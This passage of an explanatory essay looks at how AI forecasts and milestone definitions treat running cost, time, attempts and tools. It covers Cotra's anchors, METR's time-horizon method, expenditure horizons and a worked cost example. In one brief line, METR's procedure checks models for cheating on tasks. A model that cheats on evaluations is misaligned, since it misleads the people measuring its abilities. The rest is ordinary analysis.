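One of her reasons for the last step was that many neural networks already needed far more data than a person encounters in a lifetime. *Brain-inspired AGI and the "lifetime anchor"* objects that 10^15 is already an estimate of what a computer would need, so the extra factor counts the same inefficiency twice. It argues that the factor should be below one, since a laptop multiplies two numbers much faster directly than by simulating every transistor in a pocket calculator. But this argument assumes that researchers have discovered how the brain learns, so it doesn't tell us much about today's networks.

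Cotra gave the lifetime anchor a weight of only 5%. A run of 10^24 FLOP would have cost about $10 million in 2019, and she thought that if that were enough to train transformative AI, some company would probably have done it already. The largest training runs have since passed 10^26 FLOP, which is 100 times the unadjusted figure and a tenth of the adjusted one.

Her main estimates also started from running speed, but they took the amount of practice from experiments on neural networks. In simplified form:

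training compute ≈ FLOP per second of running × seconds per training example × number of examples

The middle term is how much experience the system needs before it can tell whether it did well. If the system runs at 10^15 FLOP per second and trains on 10^12 examples, training takes 10^27 FLOP when each example lasts one second and 3.6 × 10^30 FLOP when each lasts one hour. In the comments on Ngo's *Clarifying and predicting AGI* (2023), one forecaster estimated that about 10^29 FLOP would be needed and thought that Cotra and others expected something like 10^36. He attributed the difference to how much training on long tasks each side expected.

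This approach assumes a running speed but sets no limit on how long the finished system may think about a task. If a network that needs a tenth of the compute per second could do the same work by thinking longer, the formula would give a training requirement at most a tenth as large.

### Running conditions in milestone definitions

Many newer forecasts predict when AI will be able to do human work. AI Impacts' surveys of machine-learning researchers use the term "high-level machine intelligence" for the point when unaided machines can do every task "better and more cheaply than human workers". In the 2023 survey, the combined forecast was a 50% chance of this by 2047. A system that beat every professional but cost twice as much wouldn't count. The machines only have to be feasible, not in use.

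The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), a survey from April and May, uses a looser cost limit. It defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a commercially available system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. The system's inference cost must be "no more than 5x the cost of equivalent human labor". The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system exists, and expected it in 2050 if so.

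A footnote in the same survey report gives a shorter definition that uses top human performance as the threshold and sets no cost limit. A very expensive system could therefore meet the footnote's definition but not the full one.

Ngo defines a "t-AGI" as an AI that beats most human experts on most cognitive tasks when the experts have time t. A one-minute AGI, for example, has to be better than the experts at answering questions about a short text, and a one-month AGI has to be better at supervising a large project. Ngo explains in the comments that the time limit applies only to the people, and the AI can take any amount of time.

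He deliberately set operational compute aside. He expected that a system able to do a task at all would almost always need only a negligible share of the world's compute. That may be true, but even a negligible share can cost far more than an expert's wages. He also wrote before reasoning models, when running a language model for longer usually helped less.

The "Automated Coder" milestone in the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) has no stated budget. An AI company reaches the milestone when it would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. Cost and speed both affect that choice, but outsiders can't easily check what a company would choose.

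In a survey launched on 20 April 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts and superforecasters to predict the longest task horizon, at 80% success, that any model would achieve by the end of the year on a benchmark run by METR. METR's method determines how the models are run. The record at launch was 1.5 hours, and the median forecast was 3.4 hours among experts and 3.5 among superforecasters. On 8 May, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for Claude Mythos Preview. The question was still open in early December.

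| Milestone | Running cost | Time for the AI | Attempts | Tools | Human comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-level machine intelligence | Below human workers' | Not stated | Not stated | No human help | Human workers, every task |
| t-AGI | Set aside | Unlimited | Not stated | Not stated | Most experts, given time t |
| Forecasting Research Institute's AGI | Up to 5 times human labour | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | 90th-percentile professionals |
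| Automated Coder | Whatever the company accepts | Whatever the company accepts | Not stated | Not stated | The company's own engineers |
| Longest 80% horizon in 2026 | Token limit, no comparison with wages | Limited by METR | Average of six runs | Chosen by METR | Skilled contractors new to the task |

### METR's time horizon

A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a person, that the model can complete with a given probability. It doesn't measure how long the model runs. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

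The current version, Time Horizon 1.1, dates from January 2026, when METR (2026) enlarged its set of tasks from 170 to 228. They are mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR measures a horizon as follows:

1. It pays skilled professionals to do most of the tasks and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. For other tasks, it uses estimates or times from trial runs.
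2. It connects the model to tools and adjusts the software on a small separate set of tasks.
3. It runs the model six times on each task in the main set, with limits on tokens and time.
4. It looks for cheating, and checks whether the model had enough tokens.
5. It fits a curve relating the model's success rate to the human time.

The curve has the form

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

where t is the time a person needs, h is the model's 50% horizon, and b controls how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. METR fits h and b separately for each model. If h is 8 hours and b is 1, the model has an 80% chance on a 2-hour task, 50% on an 8-hour task and 20% on a 32-hour task. Its 80% horizon is therefore 2 hours.

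METR (2026) fits the curve to the average success rate on each task, so the six runs don't give the model six chances to pass. Counting a task as solved if any run succeeded would raise the horizon, though perhaps not by much. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Six chances would therefore have raised its score on these tasks to only about 67%.

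The token limit could matter more. In the AISI test described earlier, raising the limit made one model's 80% horizon on hacking tasks six times longer, which is about 2.6 doublings. METR's original 2025 study found that horizons doubled about every seven months, so raising the limit had as much effect as about 18 months of progress at that rate.

METR's own results would probably change less, because it checks whether each model had enough tokens. But if newer models need more tokens and METR provides them, the trend reflects both better weights and more operational compute per task. The trend is still a good measure of what AI can do, but it doesn't isolate the effect of training.

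A fixed cap would also distort the trend by holding back newer models more than older ones. AISI found that extra tokens rarely helped older models on hacking tasks because they soon got stuck, while models since November 2025 could make good use of budgets 10 to 50 times larger. Suppose the horizon would grow from 1 hour to 8 hours in a year without a cap, but the cap prevents any result above 4 hours. The measured horizon would then double every six months instead of every four. McFadyen and colleagues warn that tests with a fixed budget may miss more and more of what models can do as they advance.

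How an agent divides its tokens also affects the result. *When Agents Slow Down* (2026) measured four agent systems on four benchmarks with budgets from 100,000 to 100 million tokens. More tokens kept producing better solutions, but the gains eventually shrank. The study compares this with making separate attempts and keeping the best, which adds exactly 400 Elo points for every tenfold increase in tokens. If one side makes ten attempts and the other makes one with the same system, the first side has the best attempt ten times out of eleven, and odds of 10 to 1 equal 400 Elo points. Once a long run gains less than 400 points per tenfold increase, starting again is a better use of tokens, if someone can identify the best solution.

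The longest tasks are also the hardest to measure. METR considers measurements of horizons above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, and it had measured human completion times for only 5 of the 31 long tasks in the January set. It also doesn't test every model, and it may publish a result long after a model's release. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, also at METR, reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that abilities relevant to AI research were getting harder to measure.

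An 8-hour horizon doesn't mean that an employer can hand every 8-hour job to the system. METR's contractors and models start with little background knowledge of the task, unlike an employee who knows the project. METR (2026) also notes that some work is worth automating only if the system succeeds at least 98% of the time, a level of reliability that a 50% or even an 80% horizon doesn't show.

### An invented question about cost

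Suppose we want to forecast whether a model will be able to solve 60% of a set of tasks. The model solves 40% at $1 per task and 70% at $100 per task. A human expert charges $50 per task.

| Cost clause | Most the model may spend per task | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| None | Unlimited | Yes |
| Up to 5 times the human cost | $250 | Yes |
| No more than the human cost | $50 | Unknown |
| No more than a fiftieth of the human cost | $1 | No |

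The third answer is unknown because nobody has tested the model at $50. If its score rises steadily by 15 points for each tenfold increase in spending from $1 to $100, it would reach 60% at about $22 and 65% at $50, so the answer would be yes. But if most of the gain comes after $80, the answer would be no. To settle the question, someone has to run the model with a $50 limit.

The wording also has to make clear whether the limit applies to every task or to the average. Suppose software can check the answers, and the $100 runs solve everything that the $1 runs solve. The developer could then:

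1. Spend $1 on every task, which solves 40%.
2. Pick two thirds of the failures at random, which is 40% of all the tasks, and spend $100 on each.
3. Solve half of those, which adds 20 points and brings the total to 60%.

The average cost is $1 + 0.4 × $100 = $41 per task. The model passes if a $50 limit applies to the average, but fails if it applies to each task.

Failures also raise the model's cost per solved task. At $100 an attempt and a 70% success rate, each solved task costs about $143. If the expert solves every task for $50, the model costs twice as much per attempt but nearly three times as much per solved task.

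A model that fails the question may still be worth using. The $1 version solves only 40% of the tasks, but a company could try it first and pay the expert $50 only when it fails. The average would be $1 + 0.6 × $50 = $31 per task, compared with $50 for using the expert every time.

### From the first demonstration to wide use

A developer can pay almost any price for one demonstration, but most customers will compare the price with the alternatives. In the invented example, showing that the model can solve 70 of 100 tasks costs $10,000. Using it for a million tasks costs $100 million, twice what the experts would charge, and leaves 300,000 tasks unsolved.

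Ord had expected that if progress came from pre-training, the first human-level systems would cost much less than human labour. Companies could then use them at once and spend the profits on chips to run more copies. But a tenfold increase in operational compute per task can make a system up to ten times more expensive to run, so the first human-level systems might cost more than the people they could replace. That would give researchers time to study them, and governments time to see them, before they changed the economy.

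This period might be short. If the cost of matching a given score kept falling about 13-fold a year, the $100 run would cost less than $50 after about three months.

METR has proposed a measure that includes cost, the *expenditure horizon*, which is the budget at which AI and people produce the same improvement. AI is cheaper below that budget, and people are cheaper above it. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes a first test on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. METR estimated that people spent about 16 hours on each 1% speedup, or roughly $2,500 at $150 an hour. It then let six models spend up to $10,000 per run, including the compute for their experiments.

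The models' expenditure horizons ranged from $0 to $3,300. The best two models, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8, made training about 1% and 1.5% faster, respectively. METR considers its estimate of the human cost very uncertain. The models also started from a version that people had already made much faster, so if improvements get harder to find, an average over the whole contest underestimates what it would cost people to improve that version further.

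In October 2026 the median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day at list prices, and the researcher at the 90th percentile used $23,000, according to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026). An eight-hour day of human work costs $1,200 at METR's rate of $150 an hour. OpenAI presumably pays less than list price to run its own models, and its agents may do more than a day's human work in a day. Even so, these figures suggest that some employers will use expensive systems when the work is valuable enough.

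On long tasks, an AI could meet or fail a cost clause depending on how many tokens it needs. The Decoder reports that AISI estimates a task that takes a person a week requires billions of tokens. At GPT-6.2 Astra's price per token in the Zero Energy test, a billion tokens cost about $2,300. A person working a 40-hour week at $150 an hour costs $6,000, so the AI would cost less than the person if it needed 2 billion tokens and more if it needed 3 billion.

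### What a definition should fix

A clear definition of a milestone covers seven things:

- Weights and release date: which models count, whether they must be on sale, and whether the deadline applies to the release or to the test result. A company may have a stronger model that it hasn't released.
- Budget per task: a limit in dollars allows a comparison with wages, while a limit in FLOP allows a fairer comparison between models of different sizes. The definition should also state whether failed attempts and the compute for experiments count.
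- Number of attempts: how many the system gets, and whether it has to choose its final answer without help.
- Time allowed: ten copies running for an hour can cost as much as one copy running for ten hours, but they finish sooner.
- Tools: which software the system can use, whether it has internet access, and whether people may help.
- Action limits: how often and how quickly the system may act, which matters most in games and other tasks that happen in real time.
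- Human comparison: who the people are, what they already know, how long they have and what they earn. Even the choice of average matters, since METR estimates that the arithmetic mean would make its human times about 25% longer.

For the invented example, a question that fixes all seven might be: "By 31 December 2027, will a model already on public sale solve at least 60% of these 200 tasks, without any change to its weights? For each task, the model gets one attempt, 24 hours, a web browser and a program that runs code. It gets no human help, and there is no limit on the number of actions it can take. Each task may cost at most $50 at list prices, which is what a professional with five years' experience charges to solve the same task with the same tools."
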